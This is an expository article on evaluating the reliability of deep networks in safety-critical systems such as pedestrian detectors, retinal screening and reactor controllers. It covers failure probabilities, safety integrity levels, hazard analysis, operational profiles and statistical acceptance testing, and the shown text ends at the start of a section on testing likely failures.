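# Evaluating the reliability of deep learning models in safety-critical systems

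## What reliability means for a deep network in a safety-critical system

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, destroy property or badly damage the environment. Pacemakers, railway signals and aircraft flight controls are long-standing examples. Some safety-critical systems now contain a deep network, a neural network with many layers that learns its behaviour from data. Evaluating a deep network's reliability means estimating how often it will fail in use and judging whether it fails rarely enough for the people exposed to it. Most of the vocabulary comes from engineers' earlier work on evaluating hardware and, later, ordinary software.

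### From training to output

A deep network is a long calculation on numbers. For an image, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as one that turns every negative value into zero. The results are the inputs to the next layer. An image network can have tens of millions of weights, which are random before training.

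To train a network to classify images, developers collect examples and label each with the right answer. A training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of these steps, the developers freeze the weights and install the network. The classifier produces a numerical score for each possible answer, and somebody has to choose the score above which the system acts.

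The loss is an average over the training examples, so it can be very low even when the network does badly on a rare kind of example. Errors on those examples may be the ones that hurt people.

### Three networks and the people they can harm

A car's pedestrian detector marks the people in camera images so that the car can brake for them. If it misses someone, the car may hit them. If it mistakes a shadow for a person, the car may brake hard on an open road, endangering its occupants and the driver behind.

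A network that reads retinal photographs scores each one for diabetic damage to the back of the eye. When the score is too low, the patient goes home untreated and may lose sight months or years later, when few people will connect the loss with that score. A score that is too high does less harm, since the patient makes a needless visit to a specialist and takes an appointment that someone else could have used.

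A neural controller regulates a heat-producing reaction in a chemical reactor. Every few seconds it reads the temperature and pressure and sets the coolant valve. With too little cooling, the reaction speeds up and gives off more heat, until the vessel vents or bursts near workers. Too much cooling is also dangerous, though less obviously, because the reaction slows and unreacted material builds up, which may all react at once when the temperature recovers.

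### Reliability, accuracy, safety and security

Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated period or number of demands under stated conditions. An evaluator cannot test a reliability claim that omits the requirement, the period or number of demands, or the conditions.

Developers often report average accuracy, the share of correct answers on a test set. This measure counts all errors equally and depends on the mix of cases in the test set. Suppose 5% of the people who attend an eye-screening clinic have disease that needs treatment. A network that labels everyone healthy would be 95% accurate but would miss every patient who needs treatment.

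Safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and security is protection against threats, including deliberate attacks. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes both from reliability, since frequent harmless errors make a system unreliable without making it dangerous. A system can also be reliable but unsafe, such as a reactor controller that holds the temperature its designers specified when they specified an unsafe one. Security needs its own analysis because attackers choose their inputs in response to the defences, so their attacks may not follow the frequencies of normal use.

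### The probability of failure on demand

A demand is one occasion on which the system must act, such as one encounter with a pedestrian. It is easy to confuse a demand with a single input to the network. A camera may deliver thirty frames a second, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame and detects them in the next has probably not failed on that demand. For the retinal network, the natural demand is one patient's visit, which may produce several photographs.

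A failure is an event in which the system does not deliver the service it should, and the oracle is the procedure for deciding whether an output is a failure. For the reactor, the oracle can be a temperature limit checked against the plant's log. For the retinal network, it is usually a panel of eye specialists. Specialists disagree and sometimes make mistakes, so the recorded failures do not exactly match those that occurred.

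The last ingredient is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that the system will meet in use, which evaluators build from records and surveys of that use. With it, Zhao writes the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as a sum:

$$\mathrm{PFD} = \sum_{x} O(x, f(x))\, P(x)$$

Here $x$ runs over all possible demands, $f(x)$ is the system's response to demand $x$, and $P(x)$ is the probability of that demand under the operational profile. The oracle $O$ equals 1 if the response is a dangerous failure and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the probabilities of the demands on which the system fails dangerously. It assumes that the oracle is accurate and that the system starts each demand from the same state.

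The reliability of a deep network is expressed as a probability because nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which untried inputs would cause a failure. This uncertainty remains even though a frozen network normally returns the same output every time it receives the same input. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, make this argument for ordinary programs, and it also holds for networks.

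In practice, an evaluator groups demands by kind and uses the failure rate for each kind. The pedestrian detector figures below are invented.

| Kind of encounter | Share of all encounters | Share of this kind that fails | Contribution to PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.80 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000008 |
| Lit street at night | 0.15 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000015 |
| Unlit road at night | 0.05 | 1 in 500 | 0.000100 |
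| All | 1.00 | | 0.000123 |

The detector fails on about one encounter in 8,100. Unlit roads account for a twentieth of the encounters but four fifths of the failures. If the same car's driver lives in the country and meets 50% of pedestrians by day, 10% on lit streets and 40% on unlit roads, the PFD rises to 0.000815, more than six times as high. The network's weights are the same in both cases, so reliability in this sense is a property of the network and its use together.

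### Failure rates for systems that never stop acting

The reactor controller acts continuously, and each valve setting affects the temperature it will have to deal with next, so there are no separate occasions to count. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommend using a rate of failures over time for systems that actively control a dangerous process. They reserve the probability of failure on demand for protection systems that act only when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor.

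The usual model of failures over time is the Poisson process, in which the probability of failure in any very short interval is the length of the interval times a constant rate, $\lambda$ (Strigini and Littlewood, *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, 1997). The probability of running for $t$ hours without a failure is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. For example, a controller with a hypothetical rate of one dangerous failure per million hours has about a 0.9% chance of failing dangerously in a year of continuous running.

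Requirements differ greatly between the two kinds of system. Engineers usually translate the limit for airliner flight control software as $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour, while some nuclear protection systems need only a PFD of $10^{-4}$. Even at the airliner rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper.

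### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in all industries, sets limits on both the probability of failure per demand and the rate of failure per hour. It divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), level 4 being the strictest. The demand column applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the hourly column applies to those that act more often or continuously.

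| SIL | Average chance that a demand ends in dangerous failure | Chance of dangerous failure in any one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. A function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in a thousand fails about once in ten million hours.

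Choosing the wrong column can greatly overstate a system's reliability. The invented detector above, with its PFD of 0.000123, falls in SIL 3 only if demands are rare. A car in town meets pedestrians all day, and at ten encounters an hour the detector would fail about 0.0012 times an hour, more than a hundred times the upper limit for SIL 1. The network alone is therefore far from sufficient, but it may still be usable because the limit applies to the whole safety function, and a radar or an attentive driver may catch what the camera misses.

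### Debug testing and acceptance testing

People test software for two purposes, and the results of one are a poor substitute for the results of the other. Debug testing looks for failures so that developers can fix their causes, and it favours hard and suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in use, so its cases have to resemble that use. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998), which calls acceptance testing "operational testing", uses simple mathematical models of programs to compare how reliable a program is after each kind of testing, once developers have removed every failure the tests revealed. Neither approach was always better. In some cases, the method that found failures most readily left the program less reliable because the failures it found were trivial.

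Most of the evidence that this matters in practice comes from E. N. Adams's 1984 study of faults in nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Adams concluded that most of the gain from preventive repairs comes from fixing a fairly small number of frequent faults, which users encounter early.

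Fault counts can even be misleading about reliability. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes data from two releases of a large commercial system, where almost all the faults found before release were in modules that then showed almost none in operation. Those modules may have been tested most thoroughly, but the study had no record of testing effort to confirm this. The data also cover only one system.

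None of these data concern learned models, but the same arithmetic applies whatever the source of a fault. Ten thousand images that a pedestrian detector gets wrong are useful for training it, but they cannot give a failure rate without an estimate of how often cars encounter similar scenes.

Repair is also less clearly defined for a network than for an ordinary program. Frankl and colleagues doubted that even ordinary programs have well-defined "faults", since different programmers would fix the same failure in different ways. A network has no faulty line of code to fix. Developers usually add examples and retrain it, which can change every weight and may break something that used to work. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2000 that the British nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one and requires its reliability to be demonstrated from scratch. Under that rule, test results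 from before a retraining would not count as evidence for the retrained network.

### What does not carry over from ordinary software

Assurance of ordinary software depends on a specification, which Frankl and colleagues define as the set of allowed input-output pairs. A program fails on an input when its output is not allowed for that input. Nobody can write down this set for a pedestrian detector, because it would have to cover every arrangement of pixels that shows a person. The labelled images are a finite sample from the set, and some of the labels are wrong. The reactor controller is easier to specify, since engineers can at least state the temperatures it must never allow.

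Reviewers can also read ordinary code, ask why a condition is there, and check it against the specification. They can't do this with a network's weights, because a weight of 0.037 in the ninth layer has no such reason behind it. Code coverage, which measures how much of a program's code the tests have exercised, is of little use for a related reason. A single photograph exercises practically every instruction in a typical image network, so the first test gives practically full coverage, which is almost no evidence that the network has been tested well.

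Deep networks are also sensitive to changes in their input data. In Zhao's example of ordinary software, programmers can make a calculator ignore spaces, so that the same sum typed in two ways gives the same result. An image network may put two photographs that look identical to a person into different classes. Larger changes cause distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. A new keyboard doesn't change the results of a payroll program, but a new camera at a clinic changes every input to its retinal network.

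This last contrast is one of degree. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the reliability of ordinary software in one environment does not predict its reliability in another. Zhao thinks the old concepts still apply to learned systems, but that the modelling behind them gets much harder. That seems right. The definition of PFD is unchanged, but the values that go into it are hard to determine.

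### The ways a network fails

Different failures need different methods to bring them out.

| Way of failing | Example | Method that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error on a familiar kind of input | The detector misses a pedestrian in plain view | Tests on representative demands, to measure how often; searches with generated inputs, to find more cases |
| Altered input | Rain on the lens, or an attacker's sticker on a coat | Measurement of robustness (whether outputs stay correct under changes that should not matter); mathematical proof |
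| Unfamiliar input | A retinal photograph shows a disease absent from the training data | Confidence scores, and a runtime monitor that triggers a safe response when an output looks untrustworthy |
| Hardware fault | A stray particle flips one bit of a weight in the reactor controller | Fault injection, the deliberate corruption of hardware state or of a model of it |
| Harmful interaction with the rest of the system | The detector is right, but its output reaches the brakes too late | Simulated scenarios for vehicles; clinical studies for medical devices; monitoring after release |

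It makes no difference to the person in the road which row a failure came from, and failures from all five rows add to the same total. A test that runs stored images through a network on an office computer cannot reveal failures from the last two rows. The failure probability it yields applies only to the network under those conditions. The car's failure probability may be higher, or lower if the radar detects what the network misses.

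## Setting the reliability target and describing the conditions of use

How often a network may fail depends on the system around it, and engineers set the limit by starting with the harm the system could do to people. They list the hazards, trace the causes of each, decide how often each harm may happen, and allot the network a share of that rate.

### Finding hazards and tracing their causes

The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a standard way to list hazards. A team that knows the system goes through its design one flow of material or data at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "too little" and "too late" to each. For each possible deviation, the team records causes, consequences and mitigations. Part of an invented record for the coolant setting that the neural controller sends to the reactor's valve might look like this.

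| Guide word | Possible cause | Consequence | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No setting | The controller's computer stops | The valve stays where it was while the reaction heats up | A timer opens the valve fully |
| Too little cooling | The raw material differs from anything in the training data | The reaction runs away | A separate high-temperature shutdown |
| Too much cooling | A faulty sensor reads high | Unreacted material builds up | A limit on the feed when the reactor is cold |

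A mitigation can itself create a hazard. For example, a valve that opens fully whenever the controller stops will overcool the reactor, which is the hazard in the bottom row. Teams therefore repeat the study after adding mitigations.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, used HAZOP to analyse a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. They applied the guide words "wrong value" to the data passing from the vehicle's object detector to its path planner and identified misclassification as a cause, with consequences ranging from a failed inspection to a collision. Their mitigations included acoustic guidance and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects. They warn that analysts with limited experience may do such studies badly. Analysts who miss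 a hazard will not set a reliability target for it.

A fault tree attaches probabilities to these chains of events. The harm is at the top, connected by logic gates to the events that lead to it. Under an AND gate every event has to happen, so the probabilities multiply if the events are independent. Under an OR gate one event is enough, and the probabilities of rare events roughly add. Engineers can work up the tree from component failures to the rate of harm, or down from a tolerable rate to a limit for each component. Many sets of limits give the same total rate, so engineers usually try several before finding one that every component can meet.

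Not every industry accepts a failure probability for software in a fault tree. Guidance on aircraft software deliberately avoids such probabilities and calls for rigorous development instead. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, nevertheless uses one for a network that recognises airport signs, and justifies it with the same sum over inputs that defines the PFD.

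### How much harm to tolerate

The arithmetic of a fault tree needs a tolerable rate at the top, and somebody has to justify it.

One way to justify a target is to match the reliability of the system being replaced. According to Dong and colleagues, French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration applies a similar test to many new medical devices. This approach suits the reactor, where the plant may have years of logs from the old controller. It works less well when nobody recorded how often the old system failed, and an unreliable old system sets a low target.

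For cars, the natural comparison is with a human driver. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is already the legal benchmark for human driving. In an earlier consultation, the UK government had described this standard as safer than the average driver. That makes it hard to measure, because accident statistics include drunk and exhausted drivers. The government reported that respondents commonly asked what the standard would mean in practice. It published draft principles in June 2026 on topics such as hazard perception and obeying traffic rules, though an evaluator would still have to turn "careful and competent" into a number. The government planned to put a final version of the principles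 before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), which also reported the draft's publication.

A fixed numerical limit avoids that problem. Aviation regulators set one for each level of severity. Pai gives the example of a "minor" failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, which is allowed once in 1,000 flight hours. The number is easy to test against but needs to be justified, often by comparison with people or older systems. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) start from an estimate that human drivers have a severe accident about once in 100,000 hours, and suggest that an automated car should be 10 to 100 times better, which gives a limit of one collision in 1 million to 10 million hours.

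Meeting the limit may not be enough. In some British industries, such as nuclear power, operators must also reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable, taking cost and effort into account. Under such a rule, a carmaker would have to fit a cheap radar that halved collisions, even if the car already met the limit.

### Deriving a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 conflicts

Suppose a car maker accepts one pedestrian collision from missed detections per 10 million hours of driving, the stricter end of that range. Call an encounter a conflict if the car would hit the pedestrian by keeping its course and speed. Conflicts occur once per 1,000 hours, and when the detector fails, the other safeguards (radar, driver, the pedestrian jumping back) fail to avert one collision in ten. All these figures are invented. The three events sit under an AND gate, so

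$$\text{collisions per hour} = \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times p \times \frac{1}{10}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the detector fails on a conflict. Setting the left side to 1 in 10 million gives $p = 1/1{,}000$. The detector may fail on one conflict in 1,000.

The safeguards' failure rate of one in ten is the figure most likely to be wrong, because it has to hold for the conflicts that the detector misses, which are not typical. A driver who spots nine out of ten pedestrians overall may spot only half of those in dark clothes on unlit roads, whom the camera is also more likely to miss. If the safeguards fail on half of the missed conflicts, the limit for the detector tightens to 1 in 5,000.

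Oboril and colleagues have to make a similar assumption. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would cause a collision, and treat the two as independent, although heavy rain could easily raise both. Their model allows separate calculations for different speeds and kinds of driving, so independence has to hold only within each group.

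The example also assigns the whole allowance to missed detections. If the 10 million hours also had to cover brake failures and planning errors, these would enter the fault tree through an OR gate, and the detector would have a smaller share of the allowance.

### Why the unit is the encounter

Developers tend to report misses per image because their data consists of labelled images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety argument for an experimental pedestrian braking system, requires the system's recognition component to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Converting such figures into a rate per encounter requires an assumption about how misses in successive frames are related. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) treats the frames as independent trials. On that assumption, a detector that misses a person in 10% of frames would miss them in three consecutive frames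 only once in 1,000 times, and so appears to meet the limit derived above. Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, likewise calculate that a detector with a score of 90.2% would reach 97.3% by taking a majority vote over three independent frames.

Frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so glare or a dark coat that hides a pedestrian in one frame usually hides them in the next. Consider two hypothetical detectors that each miss 1% of frames, in encounters of 30 frames each. The first misses frames at random, so it practically never misses a person throughout an encounter. The second detects 99 out of 100 people in every frame and misses the remaining person in all 30. Their scores per frame are identical, but the second detector fails in one encounter in 100, ten times the limit of one in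 1,000.

Pai faces this problem with airport signs. The network is part of a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign, and his fault tree allows it to miss the sign on 2 taxi operations in 10,000. The system looks at 12 successive images and confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection. If misses were independent from one image to the next, a miss rate of up to 12.4% per image would satisfy the limit, and Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 10%. But if the misses came in blocks of 12, a 10% miss rate would mean missing one sign in ten. Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated. He defends assuming independence to write requirements but rules it out for verifying them, so the limit per taxi operation still has to be tested on real sequences.

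There is also some evidence from simulation that consecutive missed detections matter more than the total number of misses. In tests of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle in more than about 75% of frames did not further reduce collisions. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

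Counting failures by encounter requires a deadline for detection. Si and colleagues give 29 metres as the braking distance from 50 km/h, so a detector that first reports a pedestrian at 20 metres has failed on that encounter, even if it is right in every later frame.

### Writing the operational design domain

The limit of 1 in 1,000 means little without a description of where the car will drive. The operational design domain defines the conditions of place, weather, patients, equipment or process state under which the system may be used. For the detector, it might include roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less, by day or under street lights, in no more than moderate rain. For the retinal network, it would specify the camera models and the patients' ages, and for the reactor, the permitted raw materials and temperature range.

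The system or its operator should be able to check each limit during use. For example, "the camera can resolve lane markings 60 metres ahead" might be checkable in a way that "good visibility" is not. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) adds that the description should cover whatever affects perception, including how much of a pedestrian is hidden and what they are wearing, and that the required detection range should vary with the scenario.

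A narrower domain makes the target easier to meet. In the invented table of encounters earlier, excluding unlit roads would cut the failure probability from about 1 in 8,100 to about 1 in 41,000 with no change to the network. This helps only if the car detects an unlit road and hands over control safely before reaching it. Failure to do so is a new hazard for the HAZOP team to assess.

### Estimating the operational profile

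The design domain is the set of conditions that may occur in use, and the operational profile describes how often each one occurs. An evaluator can estimate the profile from logs, expert judgement or a density model, and most evaluators will need to combine all three.

Logs are the most direct source, but they cover only the places and people that somebody chose to record. They also contain few of the events that matter. At one conflict per 1,000 hours, 100,000 hours of driving would yield about 100 conflicts, perhaps only a handful of them on wet roads at night. The profile also needs to describe conflicts rather than all encounters, and the two may differ if pedestrians step out unseen more often in the dark.

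Experts can fill gaps in the logs by estimating the share of each kind of demand. Ranges are more useful than single estimates because the evaluator can recalculate the failure probability at both ends. If both results are under the limit, the uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion. If only one is, collecting more logs is worthwhile.

A density model estimates how likely every possible input is, including inputs that nobody recorded. Dong and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small hump of probability on each recorded example and adds up the humps:

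$$\widehat{\mathrm{Op}}(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

Here $X_1$ to $X_n$ are the recorded examples, $K$ is the shape of the hump and $h$ is its width. The examples need no labels, which saves a lot of money. But a small colour image consists of nearly 200,000 numbers, and no realistic set of recordings can cover a space with that many dimensions. Dong and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each image from the underwater vehicle into eight numbers, and estimated the density of those. The profile leaves out any differences between images that the compression discards, which might include the ones that cause failures.

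The method also assumes that the recordings represent actual use. Dong and colleagues point out that training sets usually don't, because developers balance them so that the network learns every category well.

### A 2026 proposal for modelling design domains

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how an unrepresentative test set can distort measured accuracy. In the example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. In Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs according to that ratio.

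That is easy with two kinds of animal, but a railway or a city has far too many combinations of conditions to list with their probabilities. Wiesbrock's September 2026 proposal is a way to build the profile from smaller pieces:

1. List the things that can occur in the domain, with their attributes, and divide each attribute into classes, such as "snow", "rain" and "dry". Every combination of classes is an abstract test case.
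2. Give each attribute its own distribution, ignoring all the others. Weather services and railway institutes can supply many of these.
3. State the dependencies in simple terms. Some are logical (no snow when it is warm), and others are loose tendencies (temperature rises towards midday), with a setting for how loose.
4. Run an algorithm that finds a joint distribution which keeps every attribute's own frequencies and follows the stated dependencies as closely as possible. The result is a Bayesian network, a graph that gives the probability of each class in view of the choices already made.
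5. Draw abstract test cases from the network, fill in exact values and turn them into scenes for a simulator.

Wiesbrock recommends dividing the classes further until the system's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but admits that this can hardly be done systematically. The evaluator can still use old test results by assigning each test to a class and weighting it by the probability of that class. The weighting changes the statistical uncertainty, because a common class with only a few old tests can dominate the result.

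The worked example is an automatic train. Its model covers weather, track made of three to seven curved or straight sections, signals, stations, woods and two roads that cross the line. High-speed lines get longer and straighter sections than urban ones. The moving objects are much cruder. Cars keep a constant speed for set periods and do not slow down for the crossing, and there are no pedestrians. Where Wiesbrock had no data, he mostly assumed that all values were equally likely. An earlier research project used a rudimentary version to produce simulated scenes for an obstacle detector, but a thorough trial on a concrete AI system, with a comparison to conventional methods, has yet to be done.

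A more basic difficulty is that the frequencies of separate conditions don't determine how often they occur together. If it rains 10% of the time and is dark 30% of the time, rain and darkness could coincide anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time. The algorithm uses whatever dependency someone has specified. If no one has specified one, it assumes independence, which gives 3%. Dangerous conditions are often combinations like this, so their probabilities most need checking against logs. The method's main merit is probably that it makes the assumptions explicit, so that a customer or an auditor can dispute them.

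### Deciding what counts as a failure

Even with the right demands in the right proportions, the evaluator needs an oracle that makes fewer mistakes than the network is allowed. Suppose a clinic permits the retinal network one wrong referral decision in 1,000 visits, but the recorded diagnoses are wrong on 1 visit in 100. Over 10,000 visits, a perfect network would disagree with the record about 100 times, and a network exactly at the limit about 110 times. The number of wrong labels varies by about ten through chance alone, so the evaluator cannot tell the two networks apart. Subtracting the expected label errors helps only if the clinic knows the label error rate to well within a tenth of a percentage point. More visits would reduce the chance variation but not the uncertainty about that rate.

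Panels of experts reduce label error less than one might hope. If three specialists each misread 5% of photographs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.7%, which is still seven times the limit. The true figure is higher because their errors are not independent, since a blurred photograph is hard for all of them. Assuming independence here is the same mistake as assuming it for video frames.

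It takes less work to have a stronger panel re-examine only the visits on which the network and the record disagree. This removes most of the false alarms, since 110 cases are few enough to study closely. However, it misses visits on which both are wrong, which may be common if the network learned from labels by the same specialists. The clinic therefore also needs to re-examine a random sample of the agreements. If specialists still differ on a visit after discussion, reporting it separately is more honest than forcing a verdict.

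The oracle's answers can even come from the network under test. When a small region of the input space contains no labelled example, Dong and colleagues treat the network's majority answer there as correct. They recognise that this answer will be wrong wherever the network is consistently mistaken.

Some errors don't matter in the situation where they occur. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, note that missing a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close but harmless when it is far away. They define failures as patterns, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames, and tie each pattern to a manoeuvre, such as a left turn across traffic. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving: A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) suggests that a position error of about a metre, half the width of a lane, typically matters because the car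 may place an object in the wrong lane.

Oboril and colleagues count an error only if it changes the safety decision of the car's planner. When one car follows another, a dangerous error is one where

$$d_{\text{perceived}} > d_{\text{safe}} > d_{\text{real}}$$

An error counts as a failure only when the car is closer than the safe distance but the system estimates that it is not. This rule keeps harmless errors out of the failure rate, but it also makes the oracle depend on the planner. If the planner's safe distance changes, the evaluator has to judge the old recordings again.

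### How a mistake in the target or profile shows up later

Collisions are too rare to reveal quickly that a figure was wrong. Suppose conflicts in the example occur every 200 hours instead of every 1,000, so that the car hits a pedestrian once in 2 million hours, five times the tolerable rate. After 100,000 hours of driving, the expected number of collisions is only 0.05, and the maker will most likely have seen none. The same driving would produce about 500 conflicts where the maker expected 100. It is therefore worth recording every quantity in the calculation, including how often the driver or the radar had to intervene.

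If the profile is wrong, the mix of demands in the logs will differ from the planned mix. The logs may contain eight times as many unlit roads as planned, or photographs from a camera that the clinic bought after the tests. The mix can also be right at first and then drift. Pai notes that a drift in the inputs changes the miss rate of an unchanged network, so his figures hold only while the inputs remain stable. Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the profile from live data and using a separate detector for sudden changes.

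If conflicts, misses and interventions all match the plan and there are still too many collisions, the fault tree probably lacks a cause. Every number can also match the plan while the target itself is wrong because it was an average. Wiesbrock imagines a system that may miss at most 1 person in 100 million on a railway track. It misses 1 in 10 billion light-skinned people and 2 in 100 million dark-skinned people, which averages to about the limit if the two groups are equally common. He argues that the limit should apply to each group separately. The evaluator has to decide whether to do this before testing, because each group would then need enough test cases of its own.

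## Estimating the failure probability from representative tests

Once an evaluator has a target, an operational profile and an oracle, the most direct way to check whether the system meets the target is to run it on a random sample of demands and count the failures. This is acceptance testing with enough cases to estimate the failure probability. The evaluator has to be able to run the network but doesn't need access to its weights or training data. Standards for conventional safety systems, including IEC 61508, already allow this kind of statistical evidence, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

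### From a sample of demands to a bound

The evaluator draws demands at random from the operational profile, so a kind of encounter that accounts for 5% of demands in use makes up about 5% of the tests. The system handles each demand from the same starting state, and the oracle determines whether it failed. The share of failures is an estimate of the probability of failure on demand (PFD). If there are no failures, the estimate is zero, but this doesn't show that the PFD is zero, so the evaluator also computes an upper bound.

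If a detector fails with probability $p$, it gets through one random encounter with probability $1-p$ and through $n$ independent encounters with probability $(1-p)^n$. The evaluator chooses $n$ so that a detector at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. For the pedestrian detector's limit of 1 failure in 1,000 conflicts, the exact formula gives 2,995 conflicts without a failure.

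A good detector can still fail this test through bad luck. Allowing one failure makes that less likely but lengthens the test, since the evaluator now needs

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

The second term is the probability of exactly one failure.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the detector fails 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
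| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before testing starts. If they plan for no failures, see one and then extend the test to 4,740, a detector exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

Collecting the demands is usually the main expense. At one conflict per 1,000 hours, 2,995 conflicts would take 3 million hours of driving, so the car maker would have to stage most of them on a test track or in a simulator, and the bound would apply to real driving only as far as the staged conflicts resemble real ones. For the retinal network, a limit on missed disease applies only to patients who have the disease. If they make up 5% of visits, the clinic needs about 60,000 visits to find 2,995 of them, and specialists have to read the images from all 60,000 to identify them.

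### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level means that a detector with a failure probability above 1 in 1,000 had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. People often mistake it for the probability that a detector that passes meets the limit, which also depends on how reliable the detectors being tested generally are.

Suppose makers submit 100 detectors. Ten fail once in 10,000 conflicts, and the other 90 fail just over once in 1,000. About seven of the good detectors will pass the zero-failure test, and so will four or five of the bad ones. More than a third of the detectors that pass will therefore be over the limit, even though the evaluator made no mistake.

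Calculating the probability that the detector itself meets the limit requires Bayesian statistics. Before testing, the evaluator states a belief about the failure probability, called the prior, and then updates it with the results. Zhao and colleagues stress that the two kinds of confidence have very different meanings, even though people use both to make decisions.

Neither kind automatically covers a wrong label or an unrepresentative sample. The bound allows only for the luck of the draw.

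### Where testing alone stops being practical

For a system that acts continuously with failure rate $\lambda$, the same reasoning gives a required failure-free operating time of about $3/\lambda$. If the reactor controller is allowed to fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, it has to run for about 3 million hours without such a failure, which would take about 342 years on one reactor. A company with 100 identical reactors could accumulate those hours in about three and a half years if it never changed the controller during that time.

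Testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the airliner limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, even with a fleet, because 1,000 aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 342 years. Littlewood and Strigini called requirements of this order "ultra-high" and argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could, on its own, give enough confidence that a system meets them. Their argument does not depend on how the software works, so it applies equally to deep networks and hand-written programs.

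Self-driving cars have the same problem. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far they would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. RAND estimated that showing the cars were 20% better than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, allowing for the deaths that would occur along the way. Zhao and colleagues cite both results as the usual benchmark for other methods.

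The pedestrian detector looks much easier to test because the fault tree assumes that conflicts are rare and that the other safeguards usually work. Directly testing for a rate of one collision in 10 million hours would take 30 million hours without a collision. Testing the detector on 2,995 conflicts can replace that test only if the maker can also justify the other two numbers in the tree, the rate of conflicts and the one-in-ten failure rate of the other safeguards.

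### Testing likely failures more often

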